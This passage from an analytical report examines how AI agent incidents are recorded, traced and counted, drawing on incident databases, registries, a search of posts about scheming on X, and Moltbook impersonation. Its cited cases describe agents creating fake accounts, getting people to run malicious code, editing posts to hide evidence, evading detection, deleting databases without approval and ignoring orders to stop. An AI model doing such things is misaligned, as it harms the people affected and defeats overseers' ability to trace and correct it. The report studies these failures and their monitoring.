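One agent researched the maintainer of an open-source project, a target much like Shambaugh, and created fake accounts to make its proposed code look popular. It then messaged real people to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. According to Mondaq, the institute told GitHub before publishing. GitHub suspended the account and worked with the institute to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the affected users. In this case the operator came forward with the records, while Shambaugh had to appeal to an unknown operator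 through his blog.

The logs mattered more because the agent had tampered with the public evidence. After a human reviewer challenged its code, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. A victim who later read only the current page would have seen the edited version. Several agents also reused credentials left behind by earlier agents, so an account name did not reliably identify one agent.

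Because the institute knew the number of runs, it could also calculate that unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8 per cent of them. The people searching for DseWiki's agents could not calculate such a rate. The institute's figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, since it had switched off the model providers' protections against hacking in order to measure the most the models could do. The institute also could not establish from the logs when, if ever, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

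The Mondaq analysis advises companies to pick one of their own agents and try to reconstruct what it did from records alone, asking, among other things, which records would still exist after 90 days. The first posts on DseWiki turned 90 days old on 22 August, about when the researchers found them. An operator that deleted its logs after 90 days would have begun losing the evidence just as outsiders learned of the posts.

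### What carries over to third-party agents

OpenAI's agents filled DseWiki without the public finding out whose they were, but this only partly supports the inference that a hobbyist's agent could do far more without being identified. OpenAI probably knew about DseWiki long before September, in which case the delay was a failure to disclose rather than a failure to trace. A hobbyist may fail much earlier, by never noticing what her agent did.

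The DseWiki case also ended with a confession. Outsiders had enough circumstantial evidence to name one company, reporters asked it, and someone there could look up the answer. With third-party agents, there may be thousands of possible operators, each with a log on a private machine or no log at all. There is also less evidence to find. The four researchers succeeded because a large number of agents with no approved way to communicate had left thousands of messages in public. An agent with its own e-mail account doesn't need to leave messages on an abandoned wiki, and a web search won't find a single e-mail it sends to the wrong person.

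Posting times can suggest whether an agent is acting autonomously, even when its operator is unknown. Li (2026) studied 55,932 agents on Moltbook over 14 days. OpenClaw wakes its agents at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. For example, gaps of 29, 30 and 31 minutes give a value close to 0, while gaps of 1, 2 and 180 minutes give a value above 1. Li classed the 15.3 per cent of active agents below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent above 1 as human-influenced. About 30 per cent fell in between.

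This seems to be the source of the Tsinghua figure that Shambaugh cited, but the figure is narrower than he made it sound. It is a share of agents, not of activity, and an agent whose owner sometimes prompts it is not a human posing as a bot. The method is also limited for attribution, because it can suggest whether a person was involved but not who the person was or which model the agent used. It depends on knowing the scaffold's schedule, and an agent that mostly answers other people, as MJ Rathbun did, will look irregular even when nobody is directing it.

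In other respects third-party agents should be easier to deal with. Someone who runs one agent has only one log to read, can read it without relying on unreliable AI assistants, and has no executives or lawyers to consult before speaking. OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki, although the company denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation. Summer Yue, by contrast, told the public about her deleted inbox. But such openness helps only with failures the operator has noticed and is willing to admit, and MJ Rathbun's operator would come forward only anonymously.

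The August search supports the view of the objectors in the first section, since people who looked independently found failures that no operator had disclosed. But those failures were at a developer, and the search does not show how common such failures are among hobbyists and firms. The closest match to the third-party problem is the group of small sites that volunteers could not link to any company. The agents involved may belong to OpenAI, another laboratory or someone at home, and no operator has claimed them so far.

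## What do incident databases record about agents?

Public collections of AI failures are the obvious place to look for patterns across many operators. Nearly all of them draw on published sources such as news stories, blog posts and security advisories. If the hobbyist's agent sends a private letter to the wrong contact and nobody writes about it, no collection will contain it. If somebody does write about a failure, the entry's usefulness depends on who compiles it and what they look for.

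### How an event gets into a general database

Anyone can submit a public report to the AI Incident Database, which depends on human editors to group reports about the same event under one number and to name the developer, the deployer and whoever suffered the harm. The database lists the MJ Rathbun attack as Incident 1373. By autumn 2026, incident numbers had reached at least 1,817, according to its *AI agent systems* page. An espionage campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has 34 reports, while the deletion of a folder holding 15 years of a family's photos has one.

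Deciding what counts as one incident takes judgement. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, and the editors gave three of these cases separate numbers, but they gave the UK AI Security Institute's 19 unsanctioned actions a single number. One older entry covers extortion campaigns, North Korean job schemes and ransomware sales together, because Anthropic had announced them together. The total therefore depends partly on how publishers group incidents in their announcements.

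Some entries are detailed enough to show the agent's mistake, the operator's mistake and the fix, especially when the operator wrote the source. In Incident 1424, Alexey Grigorev's Claude Code agent deleted the servers and database of his online course platform. According to his timeline in the AI Incident Database, he began updating his website late on 26 February with Terraform, a tool that manages servers. He forgot Terraform's state file, the record of what already exists, which was on his old computer. About an hour later, the agent ran a command without asking for approval and wiped everything. Amazon's support staff found a surviving backup, and he had the database back the next evening. In the meantime, he had turned on deletion protection and set up separate backups.

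The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on people to choose and describe its entries, and it accepts controversies as well as incidents. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, counted 2,872 separate incidents in this repository and the AI Incident Database combined, as of early September 2026. A third collection, the AI Incident Tracker at MIT, uses a language-model pipeline to sort the AI Incident Database's records into new categories and adds no events of its own (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Incident overview*). Agreement between the Tracker and the database is therefore not extra evidence that an event happened as described.

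The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger monitor that groups news articles about the same event. AI summarises each event and explains whether it is an incident, in which harm occurred, or a hazard, in which harm was only plausible. For example, the monitor lists a warning about giving agents broad access to data as a hazard, although nothing had gone wrong.

The monitor's entries are limited to what the press knew, and some contain less. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) identifies the model, Claude Opus 4.6, the scaffold, a programming tool called Cursor, and the resulting 30-hour outage at a company that makes software for rental businesses. The summary of OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026), which came three months later, describes a trend without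 naming any agent, model or victim, so nobody could use it to trace the harm to a faulty model.

Published sizes for these databases are hard to compare. Globaïa's *Real-world incident record* lists over 14,000 entries for the OECD monitor. Allmendinger and colleagues kept 6,129 incidents from it after removing events without harm and merging duplicates into the other two databases. Globaïa also lists over 5,000 entries for the AI Incident Database, far above that database's highest incident number, probably because Globaïa counted reports rather than incidents.

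### A wrong date in the DseWiki entry

The OECD monitor had an entry on the DseWiki case a day after the researchers published their findings. The 5 September 2026 version of the entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection*, dated the events from May 2023, but the agents first posted on the wiki in May 2026.

The entry's summary also presented OpenAI's ownership of the agents as fact, though the researchers had called it an educated guess. The entry listed the general public as the affected party and the harm as reputational, although the person who ran the wiki had spent hours cleaning up. The monitor did correctly classify the case as an incident and not a hazard.

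One wrong date is weak evidence of how often the monitor errs. This case was widely covered in the press, so anyone who knew the story would spot the mistake, but an error about an obscure company's agent would be harder to catch. Anyone who used the summaries to study how agents' behaviour had changed would also attribute a swarm of cooperating agents to the wrong generation of models.

### The Agent Incident Registry

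*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) argues that general databases do not consistently record important details about agents, such as how independently the agent was acting and whether a safeguard held. Ezell and colleagues made a similar complaint a year earlier. The new registry covers events made public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. It includes both physical systems, such as self-driving cars, and agents built on language models. It excludes deepfakes, ordinary chatbot jailbreaks and audits of bias in model outputs. Excluding audits matters because they are often how people find harms that are visible only in aggregate, such as a slight bias in screening job applicants.

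The compilers searched 17 kinds of source, including existing incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. To find duplicates, they looked for shared links, quotations, dates and similar titles, and a curator reviewed each possible match. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record needed at least one source that the compilers had retrieved and a word-for-word quotation establishing the event. They set aside another 52 leads that did not meet these requirements. 457 records have high confidence, and the other 30 have medium confidence because they rely on secondary reports.

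The evidence rule keeps rumours out of the count, but it does not establish that a source is right. It also excludes incidents that have not been made public. Enkrypt AI's *Submit an incident* invites anyone who has seen an agent cause a real problem to send a link to a vendor advisory, researcher's report, court filing or news report. The recipient of the hobbyist's misdirected letter has none of these. He would first have to persuade someone to publish the story, or publish it himself and hope the curator accepted it.

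The registry separates harm to a real party from harm that a researcher showed to be possible. In July 2025, a programming agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to make no changes, which the registry counts as realised harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a crafted e-mail could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data. The registry counts that case as a demonstration because no source documented harm to a customer, although the paper about it described a "real-world" exploit.

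A second label records how each event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild: an observed attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure: no attacker triggered it | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure: someone reported a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the records are of vulnerabilities and demonstrations, which almost never involve harm. Kumar and colleagues focus on the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. Of these, 81 (24 per cent) involved realised harm.

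The registry contains much less about why safeguards failed. The sources for 390 of the 487 records give no outcome for any safeguard, and the field for an agent's level of access to its tools is "unknown" in all 487. Information about financial losses and whether the damage was reversible is also too sparse to analyse. These gaps make it hard to compare remedies. A company deciding whether to limit its agents' permissions or require a person to approve risky actions could find examples of accidents in the registry, but seldom enough about the permissions and approvals in place to tell which measure would have stopped them.

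A single curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person who could see those labels checked every record. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this check can catch mistakes but cannot measure how often two people would independently agree. In 113 records, they consider it debatable whether the main cause was the agent, a person or someone attacking the agent.

Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda, a software company that sells security products for agents, and disclose this as a conflict of interest that could affect which incidents they collect and how they label them. They plan a correction process independent of their employer, but had not set it up by September. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* claims all rights in the data and asks people to get in touch before reusing it, although an open licence, which would make outside checking easier, is due with the paper.

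### Why 24 per cent is not a failure rate

The 24 per cent does not measure the chance that an agent causes harm, because a failure rate requires a count of the occasions on which agents could have failed. The UK AI Security Institute had that count for its own tests, but Kumar and colleagues have no count of agents or runs, and most successful runs never produce a public record. They reject using their figures to estimate how often agents fail or to rank companies by risk.

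The 24 per cent share of records with realised harm depends heavily on who chooses to publish. Embrace the Red, a security research website, is the largest single source, with 75 of the 336 records. None of the 75 involved realised harm. Without them, the share would rise to 31 per cent, and without the ten largest sources it would be 40 per cent. If researchers published more demonstrations, agents would look safer by this measure even if the agents in use had not changed.

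Kumar and colleagues give a statistical range of 20 to 29 per cent for the share. The range widens to between 15 and 38 per cent when they account for records from the same website tending to resemble one another. Both ranges describe uncertainty within this collection, not the risk among the many agents that nobody has written about.

The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of agent. Realised harm appears in 8 per cent of records for assistants, 24 per cent for semi-autonomous agents and 54 per cent for fully autonomous ones. These figures are weaker evidence that autonomy causes harm than they appear, because most records for assistants are vulnerabilities that someone reported before any known harm, while more than half of those for fully autonomous agents are attacks or accidents. Among accidents alone, harm occurred in all 4 records for assistants, 16 of 17 for semi-autonomous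 agents and 13 of 16 for fully autonomous ones. Autonomy may still add risk, since an agent that acts alone has more chances to do damage. The registry does not measure the size of this added risk, because it counts published events and not the time each kind of agent spent working.

Kumar and colleagues propose using the registry to find gaps in safety tests. A single well-described accident can be enough to reveal a gap, even if no one knows how common such accidents are.

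### Manifold's ledger of disclosures

Manifold Security, a company that sells software for monitoring agents, examined what companies reveal when they disclose an incident. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold's ledger contained 59 publicly reported incidents on 30 October 2026. In each one, an agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend. The incidents occurred between July 2025 and September 2026 and range from sandbox escapes to attacks on software that other programs depend on.

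Only 12 per cent of the incidents, about seven, came with the exact model and version. The disclosure fully explained the root cause in 24 per cent, about 14. Manifold also looked at core details of each agent's setup, such as its model version, standing instructions and reasoning settings, and found that 92 per cent of these details were missing or incomplete.

A developer can do less with an incident report that omits the agent's version. If a company announced that "a Claude agent" had deleted its files, Anthropic could look for that company's account, but another company using Claude would not know whether its own version had the fault or whether an update had already removed it. Without the agent's standing instructions, neither Anthropic nor the other company could reliably recreate the failure.

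The median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack much faster than that, and DseWiki more slowly. The median covers only incidents that were eventually disclosed. It probably also understates the delay for recent incidents, because those with slow disclosures were not yet in the ledger. An incident that began on 1 September could be in the ledger on 30 October only if it was disclosed within 59 days.

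Manifold benefits when people believe that companies cannot see what their agents do. When it announced $8 million of investment in March, Manifold (2026) promised customers "full runtime visibility" and described existing controls as almost wholly ineffective. This is a reason to check its judgements, particularly about what counts as a full explanation of a root cause. Anyone with the list of incidents could check whether a disclosure states an exact model version, which is much less open to interpretation.

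### Why the totals range from 30 to 487

ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022. They include deleted files and databases, intrusions into computer systems, unauthorised financial transactions and agents that interfered with controls meant to shut them down. Manifold has nearly twice as many from a much shorter period, and the Agent Incident Registry has 16 times as many. The three groups count different things, so their totals don't show how well each one searched.

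The tables published by Kumar and colleagues make it possible to narrow the registry step by step to events like those in the shorter lists:

| Records that remain | Number | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| All records | 487 | 184 |
| Only those in which the agent acted | 380 | 124 |
| Only generative AI systems | 336 | 81 |
| Only those without an attacker | 38 | 34 |

By this count, the registry contains 34 cases in which a generative agent harmed someone without an attacker's help, which is close to the Vienna total and below Manifold's. The three lists may still contain different events. Vienna's categories include intrusions, some of which may have been deliberate attacks, and Manifold's period runs to the end of September, after a summer with many disclosures about agents in tests.

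The 34 cases are the closest match to the hobbyist's situation, and they are few for a technology in such wide use. Either such accidents are rare or most of them never become public, and the registry's data are not enough to tell which.

Other collections use different criteria. The Orca AI Incident Archive had 354 entries when it opened in September 2026, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026). Of these, 70 are policy developments, 85 are research, and only 127 involve confirmed harm. The archive labels 25 entries as agents running out of control, while 55 involve thieves using stolen credentials to exploit someone else's paid access to AI. A count of "agent incidents" that includes these thefts is a poor measure of agents' own failures.

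For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera gathered 7,246 raw cases, partly from the AI Incident Database, and confirmed 188 that directly involved companies' live systems. PointGuard AI (2026), another security company, announced a tracker with nearly 80 incidents, but it counts demonstrated vulnerabilities as well as harm. Its press release claims that more than half occurred in the first 90 days of 2026, although the release is dated 18 February, the 49th day of the year.

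METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses a different criterion and includes only cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. It therefore excludes an agent that wipes a server by accident but may include one that cheats on a test without harming anyone. METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had found 44 cases, 18 of them in its own tests. It could publish transcripts of those tests because it ran them.

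METR's list gives some support to the early-warning claim. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the list includes only behaviour that somebody caught, and METR cautions that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents. Two of the cases came from companies that wished to remain anonymous, which suggests that a trusted recipient can obtain reports that would not otherwise become public.

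### Whose failures attract attention

Allmendinger and colleagues warn that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. News organisations have limited space, so they favour stories about OpenAI or Google, which interest more readers than stories about an unknown firm whose software uses the same model.

The figures are consistent with this bias but do not measure it. Allmendinger and colleagues linked 1,901 incidents to companies that file reports with the US financial regulator. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76 per cent of these incidents. OpenAI, which was not among the registered companies, had more incidents than any of them except Alphabet. These companies also have enormous numbers of users, so they would have many incidents even if reporters covered every company equally.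 Separating the two effects would require knowing how much people use each system.

Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their financial filings, fewer than 2 per cent, so a database that relied on filings instead of the press would miss nearly all of them. Such filings are meant for investors, and companies can disclose failures elsewhere, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done.

Companies that disclose more also look worse. Of METR's 24 cases from public sources, 21 came from the documents that Anthropic publishes with its models and the other three from a single OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had written more about its agents' behaviour in the places METR searched, so the difference does not show that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. A company that published nothing would not appear among these cases.

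Small harms can enter the record if the victim has an audience. The AI Incident Database has an entry for a $31.43 purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without permission. The person harmed was Geoffrey A. Fowler, a technology columnist. Thousands of people could lose similar amounts with no record except their bank statements.

Kumar and colleagues searched in English, which probably also biased their results. For some events outside English-speaking countries, they relied on the AI Incident Database's English summaries. They did not record each event's country or language, so they cannot say how much they missed. The database includes agent incidents in Thailand, Taiwan, Argentina and South Korea, but these involve a finance ministry's network, government personnel files, medical records and data from financial institutions. Such incidents are more newsworthy than one affecting a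 single person's inbox.

Incident reports also tend to blame the better-known parts of an agent. The title of one entry in the AI Incident Database describes an "OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Agent" that deleted most of a startup founder's files. It names the model and its developer but not the scaffold that gave the model access to the files, so someone searching the titles for faulty scaffolds would not find the case.

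Which parties are listed as responsible for a third-party agent depends on definitions. The AI Incident Database counts hackers who exploited one of Meta's AI systems as deployers, alongside Meta. Allmendinger and colleagues follow the EU's AI Act, under which a person using AI privately is not a deployer. In their main analysis, they also leave out companies that supplied only a component, such as a general-purpose model. If the hobbyist's agent appeared in their data, the entry would not be linked to her or to Anthropic.

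## How much goes unreported, and who could know?

The incident lists don't show whether agents seldom cause accidents or people seldom publish them. Settling this would require knowing the total number of failures, including those nobody wrote about. No source has that number for third-party agents, and the methods other fields use to estimate it are hard to apply here.

### Why nobody has the total

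Calculating the share of failures that go unreported requires the total number of failures, but public databases contain only the reported ones. If researchers knew how many agent runs there were, they could estimate the total by multiplying that number by the failure rate in a random sample of runs. But hobbyists and firms run agents on their own machines, and nobody counts the runs. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) therefore treats the harm recorded in public databases as a lower bound, and notes that the evidence may not support even an order-of-magnitude estimate of the total.

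Self-driving cars are a rare case where researchers can check a press-based incident list against mandatory reports. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and allowing for late press coverage hardly raised the correlation.

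The comparison doesn't give a precise rate of underreporting, because the state's figures include minor bumps that no editor would call an AI incident, and the database includes events outside California. The analysis also mistakenly counts 85 months in a 74-month period. Still, even in an industry with few companies and intense press interest, the database's monthly count was almost useless for estimating the number of collisions.

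Adjusting for mileage also changes the trend. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the database's monthly count of incidents stayed flat while the number per million miles fell slightly, though the fall could be chance. Nobody counts how often deepfake software is used, so Abraham and colleagues had to use the number of GitHub users who had starred it instead. GitHub stars for OpenClaw would count people who liked the program, but wouldn't show who ran it or for how long.

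### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

Statisticians sometimes estimate an unknown total from the overlap between two incomplete lists, a method they call capture-recapture. Suppose list A has 40 incidents, list B has 30, and 12 are on both. A caught 12 of B's 30, or 40 per cent. If B's incidents are a fair sample of all incidents, then A caught 40 per cent of those too, and the total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. In general:

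N = (N_A × N_B) / N_AB

N is the estimated total, N_A and N_B are the lengths of the lists, and N_AB is the number of incidents on both. The two lists in the example contain 58 different incidents, so the estimate implies that 42 are on neither.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies this formula to two sources of death records and states the four conditions the formula requires. Being in one source must not affect a case's chance of being in the other. Researchers must match the records correctly, every case must have the same chance of being recorded, and the population must not change during the count.

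The assumption that every incident has an equal chance of being listed is the biggest problem for agents. Suppose there were really 1,000 failures, and 900 of them, like the hobbyist's misdirected letter, could reach neither list because nobody published anything about them. The other 100 each had a 40 per cent chance of reaching list A and a 30 per cent chance of reaching list B. The lists would still contain about 40 and 30 incidents, with about 12 in common, and the formula would still give 100, which is right for the failures that could be listed but only a tenth of the total.

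More elaborate methods let the chance of capture vary with what researchers know about each case. But *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a study of deaths in the Gaza conflict, points out that researchers must always extrapolate from cases on at least one list to cases on none. This is defensible when the missing cases resemble the recorded ones, but an unreported harm such as a misdirected letter doesn't much resemble a reported one such as a deleted production database.

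The lists also depend on one another. Kumar and colleagues searched existing incident databases to build their registry, and most lists draw on the same news stories. A Belgian study, *Legionnaires’ disease*, had a similar problem because the microbiologists behind its second list were legally required to report cases. This dependence inflates the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. In the example, doubling the overlap to 24 would halve the estimate to 50.

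Poor matching has the opposite effect. If researchers failed to recognise 4 of the 12 shared incidents because some entries left out the operator or had the wrong date, the estimate would rise to 150. With errors in both directions, the estimate would not be a safe lower bound. Limiting the count to a fixed period would solve the problem of a changing population, but reports of recent incidents would still be arriving months later. Kumar and colleagues warn that the duplicates in their own search cannot be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found.

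### Searching users' posts

Another approach is to look for failures where users complain about them. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the system's users or developers did not intend, and for related behaviour such as openly ignoring an instruction. A post had to mention AI, contain either a word related to scheming or an expression of shock or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. They required the image or link so that they could see the transcript as well as the user's description of it.

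This produced 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, with instructions to keep anything doubtful, which left 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then read each remaining post and its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, with instructions to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. 895 posts scored 5 or more. After merging posts about the same event and removing experiments, Shaffer Shane and colleagues were left with 698 incidents. They found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of these.

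About three-quarters of the 698 scored 5, which allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility. On 52 test posts, Claude's scores agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly more closely than the reviewers agreed with each other. That is reassuring about borderline judgements, but 52 posts are too few to detect a rare error in a search this large. If Claude wrongly passed one irrelevant post in a thousand, about 180 of the 895 would be false alarms.

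The number of incidents rose much faster than the amount of complaining:

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

More talk about AI therefore does not explain the whole rise. But OpenClaw and several more capable programming models came out during these five months, so people were probably running more agents and giving them more to do. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that more use, more capable models or better-documented complaints could each account for some of the growth. Without a count of how many times agents were run, nobody can distinguish these effects from a change in how often an agent misbehaves.

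They also acknowledge that many users never report odd behaviour anywhere. Professional programmers may have to keep their transcripts confidential, and less technical users may not realise that anything noteworthy has happened. People on X tend to work in technology or follow AI closely, so the search would find more failures of programming agents than of agents in a hospital or a government office. They conclude that the true rate is almost certainly higher, but that only the developers' internal monitoring data could show by how much.

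The way the search works makes it better at finding harm to the people who run agents than harm to everyone else. An operator has the agent's transcript, while a stranger whom the agent harms usually does not. The recipient of the hobbyist's letter could post a picture of it, but a search for evidence of an AI's behaviour would probably discard the picture.

### How far the comparison with medicine goes

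Medical researchers have measured underreporting directly. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the harmful reactions found by intensive data collection with those that reached the official voluntary reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82 and 98 per cent. In general practice, the median was lower for the more serious reactions, at 80 per cent against 95 per cent for all reactions, but in hospital studies it was 95 per cent even for serious ones.

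This is good evidence that a voluntary system can miss most harms, including grave ones, even when the people expected to report are professionals. The figure itself doesn't transfer to AI agents. Underreporting is probably worse when the agent is unknown, because the person harmed may not realise that an agent was involved, whereas a doctor who suspects a drug reaction can examine the patient, look up the prescription and send a form to a known address. But a doctor gains little by reporting a familiar side effect, while a user whose agent wipes her inbox can attract thousands of readers by describing what happened. Conspicuous agent failures may therefore become public more often than drug reactions do.

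The medical range is also too wide to give a precise estimate. The Agent Incident Registry has 34 cases in which a generative agent caused harm without an attacker. If 82 per cent of such cases went unreported, the total would be about 190; if 98 per cent did, it would be 1,700. Even if the unreported share for agents fell within the middle half of the medical studies, which nobody has shown, the total would be uncertain by a factor of nine.

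Medicine's method for measuring underreporting is more useful here than the number it produced. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions that active surveillance found per 10,000 daily doses used. They worked at a drug company, Laboratorios Sophia. The equivalent for agents would compare public reports per 10,000 runs with the failures found by closely examining a sample of runs. The companies that serve the models are in the best position to do this.

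### What developers can see

The strongest objection to the claim that most failures leave no trace is that developers can see the traffic of every agent that uses the models they host. Even if no journalist covers a failure and no user mentions it on X, it still passes through a server where someone could look for it. METR's judgement that routine monitoring could have caught every case on its list supports this objection.

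Developers could also measure underreporting much as the drug researchers did. Suppose a developer picked 100,000 agent sessions at random and its reviewers found 40 harmful failures. It could then ask the 40 operators whether they had reported the failure anywhere. If two had, 95 per cent of the failures in the sample would be unreported. These numbers are invented, but a developer has or could get everything the study needs: a count of sessions, people or software able to recognise a failure, and operators willing to answer.

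Developers' disclosures so far show most clearly that they can detect deliberate misuse, such as the extortion and espionage campaigns that Anthropic made public. An agent's accidental mistake does not stand out the way a request for help with extortion does, because the customer's request was innocent and the agent appeared to carry it out.

Some mistakes would still be visible to the model's provider. *Scheming in the wild* describes an OpenClaw agent that cleared out a user's inbox while she repeatedly told it to stop. If her messages reached the model, the provider had a record of several orders to stop followed by more deletions, and software could search for that pattern. The record of the misdirected letter would contain a request to forward it, a command with an address and a confirmation from the mail program. Only the hobbyist knows the address was wrong. The harm happens after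 the letter arrives, in a conversation between two people, which Anthropic never sees.

A developer's sample would probably find most of the failures that users complain about and few of those that nobody notices. Reviewers could find more of the unnoticed failures by asking operators to check what their agents had done, as a hospital study examines patients instead of relying on their records. That would take far more effort than scanning text, and the operators who agreed might be more careful than the rest.

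Developers also cannot see some agents, or can see only part of what they do. If the hobbyist runs an open-weight model on her own computer, no traffic goes to the company that trained it. If an operator switches between providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to have done, each company sees only part of the agent's activity. Companies could pool what they know, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that nobody monitors such incidents across all models.

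Privacy terms are another limit, because a company that serves a model may agree not to keep its customers' text. This hinders tracing more than counting, since the company could classify each session as it happens and keep only the totals.

A developer can also have the records and keep the findings to itself, as OpenAI probably did with DseWiki. The evidence that developers could know how much goes unreported is therefore much stronger than the evidence that everyone else will find out from them.

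### When people pass as agents

All of these methods are for finding agent failures that nobody recorded. Incident reports can also make the opposite error and record a person's act as an agent's. If that happens often, the lists don't give a reliable lower bound on the number of agent failures.

The best evidence comes from Moltbook, a site that claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, an account by security researchers who examined the site's exposed database, reports only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple program, and a person could post as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request. The site had no way to check whether an agent was an AI.

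The researchers found the keys to agents' accounts and a way to edit any agent's existing posts. A threatening message under a known agent's name might therefore have come from the agent, its owner or somebody with no connection to either. According to Gal Nagli, who led the work at Wiz, nobody could verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one (Fortune, 2026).

That shows impersonation was easy, but not how common it was. Li (2026) tried to find out in *The Moltbook Illusion* by tracing six themes that had made headlines back to the accounts that started them. The themes included claims of consciousness, an invented religion and manifestos against humanity. None began with an account whose posting times were clearly regular enough to suggest an agent running on its own schedule. After the site went down for 44 hours and every account had to log in again, manifestos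 against humanity fell from 0.43 per cent of posts to 0.06 per cent. Li concludes that people had been driving the manifestos.

This evidence is suggestive but weaker than Li makes it sound. Posting times were not significantly linked to the content of the posts or the characteristics of the accounts' owners, so the argument that irregular timing means human involvement depends mainly on what happened after the shutdown. Li describes this in two ways. In one description, irregular accounts came back first and made up 87.7 per cent of those posting in the first six hours. In the other, agents on regular schedules resumed before their operators returned. The drop in manifestos might also mean only that a joke had stopped being funny.

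People can also be involved in ways that leave the agent partly responsible for the result. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who got round Moltbook's checks to run spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions for other agents. It also describes operators who shaped their agents' beliefs and posting habits through files such as SOUL.md. A list of agent failures should leave out the spam campaigns and planted instructions. Where an operator used a file, an agent did act, but it is unclear how much of its conduct came from the file. An entry labelled only "Moltbook agent" does not distinguish the two cases.

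The same doubt applies to the most famous case of the period. Days after the attack on Scott Shambaugh, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* argued that public information could not show whether MJ Rathbun was an agent acting alone or a person pretending to be one. Shambaugh later published an activity chart that made a human author unlikely but could not rule out an order from the operator. *Scheming in the wild* still gives this case its highest score, 8 out of 9, based partly on the personality file that the anonymous operator released. If the operator lied about the file or about not ordering the attack, the highest-scoring of the 698 incidents would be an agent obeying a malicious person.

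Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to keep fakes out by marking down jokes, promotions and implausible claims. They regard links to shared chats as the most reliable evidence, because users cannot alter them. But those links come from chatbot websites, and the usual evidence for an agent that runs commands on somebody's own computer is a screenshot, which is much easier to fake.

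## What can be learned from a failure that cannot be traced?

Datadog's engineers never learned who ran hackerbot-claw or whether it really used Claude, but they fixed the vulnerability on the same day it was exploited. The hypothetical example of 1,000 failures counted only the ten attributed ones as usable, but people might likewise have learned something from the 40 that were reported and could not be attributed.

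How far this reply goes depends on what people want from an incident, because different uses need different facts:

| Use of an incident | Facts it needs | Facts it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a kind of failure occurs | What happened, and good evidence that an agent did it | Operator, model and scaffold |
| Protecting the exposed party or platform | The account, permission or flaw that let the damage happen | Operator, model, scaffold and often whether an agent was involved |
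| Designing tests | The task, the agent's tools and permissions, the state of the system, and whether there was an attacker | Operator and usually the model |
| Correcting a model or scaffold | The component at fault and its version, the agent's instructions and activity log, and someone able to make the change | The operator's name, if the records are available without it |
| Estimating rates or trends | The number of runs that could have failed, and a consistent way of finding failures | Operator, and also the model unless the aim is to compare models |

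### Proof, protection and rates

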